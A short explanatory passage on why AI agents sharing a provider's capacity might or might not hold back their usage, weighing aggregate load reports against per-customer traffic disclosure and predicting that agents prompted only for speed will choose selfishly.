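A provider's load report normally gives only totals, so publishing it probably wouldn't produce this kind of restraint. Showing each customer's traffic to all the others might, but it would reveal customers' business activity to their competitors. An agent whose prompt asks only for the fastest answer to the current request resembles the agents in the short-term version of the market, so a provider should expect it to choose selfishly.
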